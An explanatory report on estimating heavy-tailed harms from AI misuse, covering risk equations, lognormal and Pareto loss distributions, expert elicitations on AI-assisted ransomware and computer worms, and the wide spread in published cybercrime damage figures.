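# Estimating Heavy-Tailed Harms from AI Misuse: Expert Judgement and Actuarial Models

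## The quantities in a misuse estimate and what a heavy tail does to them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal might have a language model write phishing emails or look for flaws in a company's software, or a terrorist might ask one for help with a pathogen. Few recorded attacks can be clearly traced to AI, so analysts cannot estimate future harm by adding up past damage and projecting it forward. Instead, they break the harm into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates.

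AI developers want misuse estimates because their published safety frameworks require extra safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. They have mostly judged that level by what a model can do in tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue for judging it by expected harm, partly so that outsiders can compare one company's limit with another's. Two state laws they cite, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already define catastrophic risk by a number of casualties or a sum in dollars. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Insurers have been making this kind of estimate the longest. They price cyber policies from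 frequency (claims per policy) and severity (average cost per claim), which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes as the basic components of what an insurer pays out.

### The risk equation

For misuse, the usual formula is:

**expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

"Expected" here means the average over many imaginary repetitions of the same year. The four numbers on the right are the risk factors. One is a probability, which stays between 0 and 1, and the other three, the quantity factors, have no natural upper limit. Anterola and colleagues merge the first two factors into a single volume of attacks. What insurers call frequency is roughly the product of the first three.

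*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the nonprofit SaferAI, works through a case of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In this case, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, steal data and then encrypt the companies' files. The report starts from a baseline, the risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI.

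- **Attackers: 10.** The report starts from about 700 crews that rent ransomware from its makers. It then keeps only the share with the right size, targets and methods.
- **Attempts: 200 per group per year.** Staff time suggests a ceiling near 150. Working backwards from known successes gives about 350. The authors settle in between.
- **Probability of success: 6.4%.** An attack has to get through eleven steps, from scanning for targets to encrypting the files. Two are practically certain, and the other nine have chances between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they leave about one attempt in sixteen.
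- **Damage: $815,000.** This is $650,000 in recovery costs plus an average ransom of $165,000, which allows for the 70% of victims who pay nothing.

The product is 128 successful attacks and about $104 million a year. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the ranges they give show why. They put the number of groups between 1 and 40, and changing that factor alone moves the total from $10 million to $417 million.

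Uplift is the change in a factor, or in the total, when attackers use AI of a stated capability. It is usually a ratio to the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system lets each group make 300 attempts instead of 200 and raises the chance of success from 6.4% to 9.6%. Both factors rise 1.5-fold, so total harm rises 2.25-fold, to about $235 million.

Some authors subtract instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which models novices trying to make a dangerous pathogen, defines uplift as the risk with the AI assistant minus the risk without it. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when the baseline is uncertain. If the true number of ransomware groups is 40, the ratio in the illustration is still 2.25, but the difference grows from $130 million to more than $500 million, so the ratio is easier to estimate. But a developer or regulator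 needs the difference, and therefore the baseline, to know how much harm a model adds.

Multiplying four averages also gives the right average only if the factors do not move together. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they ignore one likely link, which is that more people may try an attack once it works more often. When factors rise together like this, the simple product is too low.

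### Doubt about the average, and variation around it

A figure like $104 million leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a true value, such as how many ransomware groups of this type are active, and better evidence reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation from attack to attack, or year to year, that would remain even if analysts knew every true value.

In the ransomware example, suppose analysts knew for certain that criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, each with an independent 6.4% chance of success. Luck alone would make the number of successes vary between about 107 and 149 in nineteen years out of twenty. Uncertainty about the number of groups moves the expected count between 13 and 512, so ignorance affects the count much more than luck does. Damage per attack, by contrast, would vary widely even if analysts knew the average exactly, because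 one victim restores everything from backups over a weekend and another stops production for weeks.

The definition of the event also matters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a harm can look improbable per interaction and highly probable per year. In its example, a single ransomware attempt fails about 94% of the time, but a year without any success would be almost impossible. The paper also describes how a regulator facing epistemic uncertainty could use a high estimate of the probability, to err towards caution, or a low one, to avoid needless rules. When the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40, that choice alone could determine the outcome.

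The SaferAI method covers only epistemic uncertainty. Its experts give a best guess and a range for the average value of each factor, and a simulation draws thousands of combinations from those ranges. The output is a range of plausible averages, which is narrower than the range of plausible outcomes for a single year. Murray and colleagues say that this probably underestimates total risk when the underlying distribution has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. The averages may also be too low, because people asked for a best guess tend to report the most likely value, which can be far below the average when a quantity is highly skewed.

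### Two heavy-tailed families

Wealth, city sizes and financial losses can vary a hundredfold, unlike adult height. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare so slowly that a few of them can make up much of the total. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024), a paper on how neural networks train, formally defines a heavy tail as one where the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Two families of distributions that meet this test are very common in work on losses.

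A quantity is **lognormal** if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe it: the median, which half of all values exceed, and σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The average follows from them:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Because the mean grows exponentially with σ², a modest increase in spread can raise it greatly without changing the median.

The **Pareto** distribution has a simpler formula. For losses above some minimum u,

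P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

where α is the tail index. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. At α = 2, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer. At α = 1 it is only ten times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size contributes as much to the total as the step before. The mean is αu/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them, carries the same information in a shape parameter, ξ = 1/α. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state the general rule: the average of the nth power of a Pareto quantity is infinite whenever α is n or less. For the mean (n = 1) and the variance (which needs n = 2), that gives:

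| Tail index α | Shape parameter ξ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | below 0.5 | finite | finite |
| above 1, up to 2 | 0.5 up to, but not including, 1 | finite | infinite |
| 1 or below | 1 or above | infinite | infinite |

Chen and Wang concede that the world's money is finite, which limits what any attack can cost, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better than the alternatives. In practice, when a model has an infinite mean, the average loss an analyst calculates depends on the largest loss the analyst allows for. This may apply to misuse estimates, since two studies Chen and Wang cite put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

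A lognormal, by contrast, has a finite mean and variance for any σ. Yet it can look much like a Pareto over the range where data exist. For example, the tail of a lognormal with a median of $1 million and σ = 2.8 falls about as fast around $100 million as that of a Pareto with α = 0.7. The matching α is about 1.0 around $1 billion and about 1.3 at $10 billion. The lognormal's tail eventually becomes thinner than a Pareto's, but only at sizes that few datasets reach.

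### How agreement on the typical attack hides a fifty-fold gap

That lognormal comes from two plausible expert judgements, that the median successful attack costs $1 million and that one in twenty costs more than $100 million. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so σ = ln(100)/1.645 ≈ 2.8. The mean is then $1 million × exp(2.8²/2), or about $50 million.

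A colleague who also says $1 million, but believes that nearly all attacks cost about that much, has a mean of $1 million. The two agree about the typical attack, but their means, which go into the risk equation, differ fifty-fold. Even a colleague who accepts a fair amount of variation has a mean far from the original estimate, as the first row of this table shows. The median is $1 million in every row.

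| 95th percentile | σ | Mean damage | Share of all damage from the costliest 5% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.4 | $2.7 million | 40% |
| $100 million | 2.8 | $50 million | 88% |
| $1 billion | 4.2 | $6.8 billion | 99% |

In the middle row, about 92% of attacks cost less than the mean. The most likely damage, at the peak of the curve, is roughly $400. An expert could spend a career responding to incidents and rarely see one with damage close to the mean.

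Real loss records also have gaps between the mean and the median, though the published ones are smaller than fifty-fold. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found that mean losses in consumer surveys and complaint data were about 4 to 14 times the median. Medians for companies are easy to find, but the mean can't be inferred from a median alone. Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median loss in public incident records at almost $3 million, fifteen times its 2008 level.

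Part of the spread comes from mixing victims of very different sizes. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) counts insurance claims of $5 million or more from 2020 to 2024. Companies with under $2 billion in revenue had 66 claims that large out of 8,936, and bigger companies had 56 out of 235. The bigger companies therefore filed under 3% of all claims but almost half of the very large ones. An estimate of average damage depends heavily on how many big companies the analyst expects attackers to reach.

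### Why the average jumps

Averaging recorded losses does not remove the need for judgement, because a single attack can change the average greatly. Suppose fifty attacks have cost $500 million in total, an average of $10 million each. If the fifty-first costs $1 billion, the average rises to $29 million, although the underlying risk has not changed. The average then falls slowly until the next very large loss. Under the lognormal with σ = 2.8, about one attack in 150 costs more than $1 billion, so a record of fifty will usually contain none and its average will be too low.

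More data improves the estimate of the average, but slowly. The standard deviation of that same lognormal is about fifty times its mean, so an analyst would need some 250,000 recorded attacks to get the standard error of the average down to 10% of the mean. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, 100 attacks would be enough.

Errors in the records make things worse. Florêncio and Herley calculate that in a survey of 1,000 people, one respondent who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national total, because each answer stands in for 200,000 people. Since losses cannot go below zero, an exaggeration at the top has no equally large understatement to cancel it. They also simulated a survey with no errors at all, drawing 1,000 honest answers from a Pareto distribution that matches American household wealth, and repeated it 100 times. The averages still scattered widely around the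 true value. (Their paper gives the exponent as 2.32, but it uses a convention one higher than the tail index here, so α is 1.32.)

The distribution in that simulation had a finite mean, so the averages could settle towards it. When α is below 1, the mean is not finite, and the largest observation stays comparable in size to the sum of all the others. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) gives the example of α = 0.5, where the largest observation makes up about half of the total on average, however large the sample.

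## What experts were asked and how far apart their answers were

Records of past attacks cannot be used to estimate the averages in the risk equation, so analysts rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into numbers with stated uncertainty. SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, have both published elicitations on AI and cyberattacks in enough detail to see where the experts agreed.

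### The IDEA protocol and SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study the question alone and write down an estimate with their reasons. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a moderator, who tries to clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence but does not push for agreement. Each expert then makes a final estimate in private, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

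Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested the protocol on a single probability, that of a criminal group creating and deploying working malware after gaining access to a large company through a targeted phishing email. The researchers gave 25% as the chance without AI. They described the AI's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts looked at five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and estimated the group's chance if each puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve. Of twenty people invited, seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the researchers then excluded two who had misread the question. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI models of the time and to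 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The experts worked in two groups. On the last puzzle, the three in one group settled on 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other both settled on 38%. The groups' answers differed by only about a factor of two, but each group had already discussed four puzzles together, so these are closer to two opinions than to five.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

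For their December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on governments. Human experts estimated uplift in only one, the ransomware scenario with a baseline of about $104 million a year. The authors approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part.

The report again describes an AI system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve. Five tasks from Cybench and five from BountyBench served as capability levels. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. For every risk factor at every level, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For instance, an expert might answer 15 criminal groups, no fewer than 8 and no more than 60, with 80% confidence. The protocol lets experts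 choose the confidence themselves, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, because its designers think this reduces bias in how sure people claim to be.

The scenario has ten factors to estimate, counting the separate steps of the attack, so one round required 50 sets of four numbers, each with written reasons. The authors left out any step with a baseline chance of 85% or more, which AI could raise by less than a fifth. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) led an online workshop where the experts discussed their answers. The process takes weeks or months of skilled people's time, so the other eight scenarios had no human panel.

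The experts disagreed much more about the quantity factors (attackers, attempts and damage) than about the probabilities. As the imagined AI solved harder tasks, their disagreement grew for the quantities but stayed about the same for the probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that both patterns could arise because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Experts who closely agree on each step can still disagree about the whole attack, because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together. If one expert's answers are a tenth higher than another's on each of nine steps, their overall chances of success differ 2.4-fold. But a probability cannot exceed 100%, so from a baseline of 6.4%, no expert can argue for more than a 16-fold rise in the chance of success. The number of attempts has no such limit, and an expert could argue for a hundredfold rise.

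### How well the experts judged their own uncertainty

If experts with unusual answers also expressed more doubt, the ranges they gave could help an analyst decide whom to trust. To test this, Murray and colleagues calculated, for each expert, the rank correlation between the width of each range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the guesses moved away from the group, and 0 would mean no connection.

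The nine correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore widened their ranges when their answers were far from the group's, and others hardly did. Giving extra weight to narrow ranges would sometimes reward overconfidence. However, the test measures distance from the group, not from the truth. An expert with better information than the rest would be right to hold an unusual view with a narrow range, and all nine might be wrong together. No dataset links a benchmark score to the number of ransomware groups, so there was nothing to check the answers against.

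A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same number at every capability level, although each level assumed a more capable AI than the last. Such answers matter in a panel of nine. For each draw, the simulation that produces the total picks one expert at random and uses that person's answers for all the factors, so each expert's answers are used in about a ninth of the draws.

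The simulated totals were very skewed. At both capability levels that the authors compared, at least three-quarters of the totals were smaller than the mean. One or two experts with very large estimates can produce this pattern. The tail was heavier at the higher capability level, even after the authors rescaled the distributions to have the same middle spread. This heavy tail reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the average, since the method leaves out variation between attacks.

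### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They described five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each. They prompted it to break the benchmark task into parts, judge how hard the parts were, give a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and then give final numbers. They used one round because a second did not noticeably improve the answers. One human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

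The simulated panel also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison with the nine humans. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. The risk equation multiplies these quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be less than 3% of the human figure. The human panel did estimate much larger increases in total risk than the model, in some cases more than ten times larger.

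The five simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. This might be a sign of real agreement, but all five came from one model, and Murray and colleagues suspect that the descriptions were too similar to bring out different opinions. The humans became less sure as they moved from current AI to systems that nobody had seen, and the tails of their totals got heavier, while the simulated experts' uncertainty hardly changed. For an estimate that depends on the tail, this difference in uncertainty matters more than the difference in best guesses.

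With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm was below the baseline in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the model predicted that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The rest of the drop occurred because the model often gave a narrow, symmetric range where the baseline range was wide with a long upper side, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

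The comparison with humans covers one model and one scenario, so it is weak evidence for the other eight. The authors suggest that the results may be useful for ranking risks, but rankings that depend on quantities are also doubtful, because the model's error in estimating quantities may vary between scenarios.

### GovAI's survey on computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied a rarer and much larger kind of attack in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by GovAI. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer without the attacker having to break into each one. The report covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which the authors estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion in 2017. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", their term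 for code that takes control of software used on more than 10 million systems, with extensive privileges and without the victim doing anything.

Respondents were asked to compare two situations. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

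Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people to take part. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts responded, two of the experts to a shorter version. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, all 13 superforecasters responded again, but only 4 experts did. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid anchoring the answers. Because there was no discussion stage, the answers are more independent than SaferAI's, but respondents had no chance to discover that they had understood a question differently, which was a real problem in the pilot.

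The study estimated risk both with a model that multiplied separate components, much as SaferAI did, and by asking experts about total risk directly, in case the model was wrong.

### What went into the worm model

The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, the chance of an attack in a given year is

pᵢ = capability × willingness

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a damaging worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would do so if able. The model then calculates the chance that at least one class attacks, and multiplies it by damage:

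expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

The result covers only the first major worm of the year, because one attack could prompt either better defences or imitators.

The table gives the median answers for the baseline, in per cent. Each cell lists the authors' answer, then the experts', then the superforecasters'. Capability is split into developing the elite exploit and doing everything else needed to build the worm.

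| Attackers | At least one is willing | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Individual professional hackers | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| State-level teams of 100 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| State-level teams of 1,000 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

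In all three sets of medians, individual hackers are willing but unable, and the most capable states are able. The medians differ most on willingness in the lower three rows. For example, the authors put the chance that any criminal team would launch such a worm if it could at 4%, while the median superforecaster put it at 90%. Individual answers varied even more than the medians. Some experts gave second-tier states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%.

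Multiplying the medians in each row and combining the rows gives an annual chance of a major worm of roughly 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. The study's own figures differ because it simulated full distributions, but the medians show where the groups disagree. In the authors' and experts' answers, most of the risk comes from the strongest states, while in the superforecasters' answers most of it comes from criminal teams and second-tier states, so a government trying to reduce the risk would act quite differently depending on which group it believed.

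Halstead and Righetti's results support their conclusion that the three groups broadly agree on the order of magnitude of the risk, but the study's design made agreement easier to reach in three ways.

Every group's result uses the same damage estimate, $1 billion to $150 billion. The authors set this range themselves instead of asking respondents, because they considered damage more a question of economics than of cybersecurity. Damage is the factor on which people who agree about the typical attack can differ fifty-fold about the mean, and the model could not reflect any such disagreement.

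Second, the model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, although respondents did estimate it. The survey asked whether at least one member of a class would be willing, which turned a quantity into a probability that cannot go above 100%. The authors say that including the number as its own parameter might have been better. The model also assumes that either everyone in a class is capable or no one is. Respondents put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If 0.1% of them could develop an elite exploit, there would already be 10 to 100 such people, but the model treats the same 0.1% as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole class has the ability.

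Third, the groups were not fully independent. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and where evidence on capability was ambiguous, the authors moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey. They did not do the same for willingness, where their estimates remained furthest from everyone else's.

### Asking for the total directly

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the total risk without going through the model. These are the medians for 2026, with the baseline probabilities worked out from the reported increases:

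| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI makes elite exploits much easier | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI makes elite exploits much easier | $67 billion | $33 billion |

In every group and on every question, the risk is roughly three to five times as high in the AI scenario, but estimates of the risk itself vary much more. In the AI scenario, the experts' chance of a very large worm is almost three times the superforecasters'. The expected damage also depends heavily on how it was estimated. Halstead and Righetti combined the baseline chances in the first row with an assumed damage of $10 billion to $100 billion, and got $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion)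 and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). When the same survey asked the same people about damage from all worms, their totals were six and ten times higher, respectively.

Most of the extra harm probably comes from the tail. For the higher totals, respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in its range and added the results. The median expert gave a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The first adds $20 million to $200 million to the expected damage, while the second adds about $1 billion to $9.5 billion, almost fifty times as much. The second alone could exceed the $2.4 billion estimate, which assumes that no worm costs more than $100 billion.

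Respondents could correct the calculated total if it did not match what they believed, so the high figures are not just a product of the arithmetic. Halstead and Righetti still find them implausible. Two worms since 2009 have each cost at least $1 billion, which implies about a 13% chance of such a worm per year and damage on the order of $1 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference, since the authors expect the largest attacks to account for most of the harm. But seventeen years without a trillion-dollar worm is little evidence against the median expert's estimate of about one in a thousand years. People are also poor at distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and here that difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars. It is unclear from the survey whether respondents had a considered view of the extreme cases or just entered a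 small number in the last box.

The model gave a lower estimate of the effect of AI, with elite exploits in the hands of many more hackers adding roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Within each group, the 90% intervals for the model's results span one to two orders of magnitude.

The first wave also covered two ways of limiting the danger. One was to keep the AI model private behind safeguards, and the other was to give selected software companies and security firms a four-month head start before open release. The median respondent in each group thought either measure would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled hackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the flaws.

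The first-wave forecasts of when AI would make elite exploits this accessible are already out of date. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster in about 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative, and say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model at Mythos's level, without safeguards, would meet their definition. The estimates for the AI scenario do not depend on when it arrives, but the baseline estimates assume that AI stopped improving in 2025, so they no longer describe the present.

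## Why estimates of attackers, attacks and damage differ so much

The nine experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities, and published estimates of cybercrime also disagree about them. Some of this disagreement comes from unclear questions, which an analyst can rewrite, but the rest would remain even if every question were clear.

### What counts as one attacker, one attempt and one loss

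An "attacker" can be a person, a gang or a country. Halstead and Righetti count each state as one attacker, so their most capable class has only about five members. One is China, whose military reportedly has as many as 60,000 cyber staff. China is therefore one attacker if an expert counts states, up to 60 if the expert counts teams of 1,000 (the size the study uses to describe this class), and up to 60,000 if the expert counts people.

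Criminals are just as hard to count, because many now buy or rent their tools from specialists. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how this trade brought in organised criminals with little technical skill. If one developer rents ransomware to 700 crews of ten people, the number of attackers could be counted as 1, 700 or 7,000.

Experts can count attackers as groups or as people, as long as the other factors use the same unit. The ransomware baseline of 10 groups making 200 attempts each gives the same 2,000 attempts as 100 people making 20 each. But if an expert counts people and the analyst multiplies that count by attempts per group, the total is ten times too high.

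An attempt can mean a whole campaign or an attack on a single target. WannaCry was one attack by one state, and it infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. For everyday attacks, the count depends on how serious an event must be to be included. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, uses a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. It estimates that the affected businesses faced about 20 attacks each, or about 12 million a year across the country's 1.4 million businesses with employees. But only 16% of the affected businesses reported a harmful result, such as stolen money or corrupted software. That is about 100,000 businesses, less than a hundredth of the number of attacks.

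Even the average of 20 is uncertain. It comes mostly from the 29% of affected businesses that reported attacks weekly or more often, each counted as having 52 a year. If those businesses were attacked daily, the average would be about 110.

Damage estimates depend even more on what is counted. The Bitcoin addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, while Halstead and Righetti put the total damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, at least 4,000 times as much. For NotPetya, they found one academic study that explained its method. In that study, eight companies hit directly lost $1.8 billion, and firms further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue. GovAI's worm report counts lost revenue like this, while its cybercrime report leaves it out, along with stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, because such losses are hard to measure.

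Unclear units can therefore change an estimate by orders of magnitude, but they explain differences between published figures better than disagreement within a panel. SaferAI's experts all worked on the same scenario and had a baseline number for each factor. This largely fixed the units, but the experts still disagreed widely about the quantities.

### Attackers do not report, and most victims do not either

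Nobody keeps a register of criminal groups, so analysts rely on victims' reports. The best-known source is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. Its head estimated that only 10–12% of American cybercrime victims filed complaints in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate global losses by multiplying the FBI's total by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP, and dividing by the share of crime that victims report. The result is about $630 billion a year if that share is 10%, and $70 billion if it is 90%. The higher figure also depends on unreported crimes costing as much as reported ones, but people who lose a lot may be more likely to complain.

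Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of yearly cybercrime damage, 20 of which they calculated themselves from other people's data. The estimates range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest figures come from a 2018 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, whose three models gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two models leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate what companies would lose if attackers succeeded everywhere. The second also treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third uses about 900 recorded incidents, which were unusually costly, and assumes that whole industries lose the same share of their revenue as the victims did. Lukosiute and colleagues regard all three results as theoretical maximums, which means that much of the thousandfold range reflects the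 difference between actual and possible losses.

### How GovAI arrived at $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues build their own estimate from three sources. For businesses, they start with the UK survey, in which 43% of businesses noticed an attack, 16% of those suffered harm, and the worst incident at a harmed business cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives an average of about $730 per British business, including those that lost nothing. They then multiply by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. This gives about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

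The multiplier of 3 is a guess. It would be 1 if the worst incident were the only cost, and 20 if all 20 attacks were as bad as the worst. The total for businesses would be about $60 billion in the first case and $1.2 trillion in the second.

The estimate for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which covered six kinds of crime, including card fraud and goods that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation, scale it up because the six crimes are only part of cybercrime against individuals, and extend it to all American adults and then to the world, which gives about $200 billion. They list the six crimes' share as 14% for 2024, but their calculation uses the 2019 share, 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate for individuals to about $440 billion and the overall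 total to about $740 billion.

The third source is spending on cybersecurity, which three market research firms put at between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. The estimate uses half of $200 billion, because some of the money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. The true share is unknown, so half is an assumption.

Together these add up to $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The upper end looks low, since changing only the multiplier for business incidents could push the total past it. The estimate is still good enough to rule out figures like $22.5 trillion, but it is less useful for deciding when AI has done too much harm. Some AI companies' safety frameworks have used a threshold of around $100 billion in damage. To add that much, AI would have to raise cybercrime damage by 100% if the baseline is $100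 billion, by 20% if it is $500 billion, and by 10% if it is $1 trillion.

### A few answers can decide a survey

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys to complaint data because surveys also reach victims who never complained. But Florêncio and Herley had criticised this kind of survey, in which each answer stands in for thousands of people and one exaggeration can add billions to the total. A small number of people suffer most of the losses, so even a sample that represents the population well can misrepresent the losses. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that in most surveys the majority of the estimate comes from a few unverified answers, sometimes only one or two.

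Estimates from surveys like this can change greatly from one year to the next. According to Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims*, the US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion by 2008. The amount stolen is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in two years.

In both surveys behind the $500 billion, a small number of victims determine the average. Only about 150 of the 2,180 British businesses suffered harm. If every business in the sample had equal weight, each dollar of reported loss would add about $110,000 to the global total, so a single firm that overstated its loss by $1 million would add $110 billion. Fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees gave cost data. Since some companies employ more than 100,000 people, the average also depends on whether one of them is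 in the sample. In the American survey, which Herley himself co-wrote, bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49, and only about 1.1% of respondents, or roughly 110 people, lost money that way.

Loss estimates for individual worms are also unreliable. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer collected published losses from major cyberattacks since 1998, including $65 billion for the SoBig worm and $67 billion for MyDoom. Halstead and Righetti found no calculations behind any of the figures, many of which came from consultancies that may benefit from large numbers. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of SoBig's damage ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer chose the higher figure, partly because he wanted to show that even high estimates put cyber risk below what many people claim. His list is therefore too high to use as a best estimate. Halstead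 and Righetti relied only on WannaCry and NotPetya, and even for NotPetya, different methods gave totals from $2.6 billion to $17 billion.

Poor data is the best-documented reason why published damage figures differ. Its effect on an expert panel is less clear, because experts with little evidence might all rely on the same well-known figure and agree for that reason alone.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

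Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the true number of attackers lies within a factor of 10 of the best guess in either direction, and is equally unsure about attempts and damage. When numbers multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of the logarithms if the errors are independent. For lognormal quantities:

- σ of each quantity = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40
- σ of the product = √3 × 1.40 ≈ 2.42
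- 90% range of the product = a factor of exp(1.645 × 2.42) ≈ 54 either way
- mean of the product ÷ median = exp(2.42²/2) ≈ 19

If the median total is $100 million a year, the 90% interval runs from about $2 million to $5.4 billion, and the mean is $1.9 billion.

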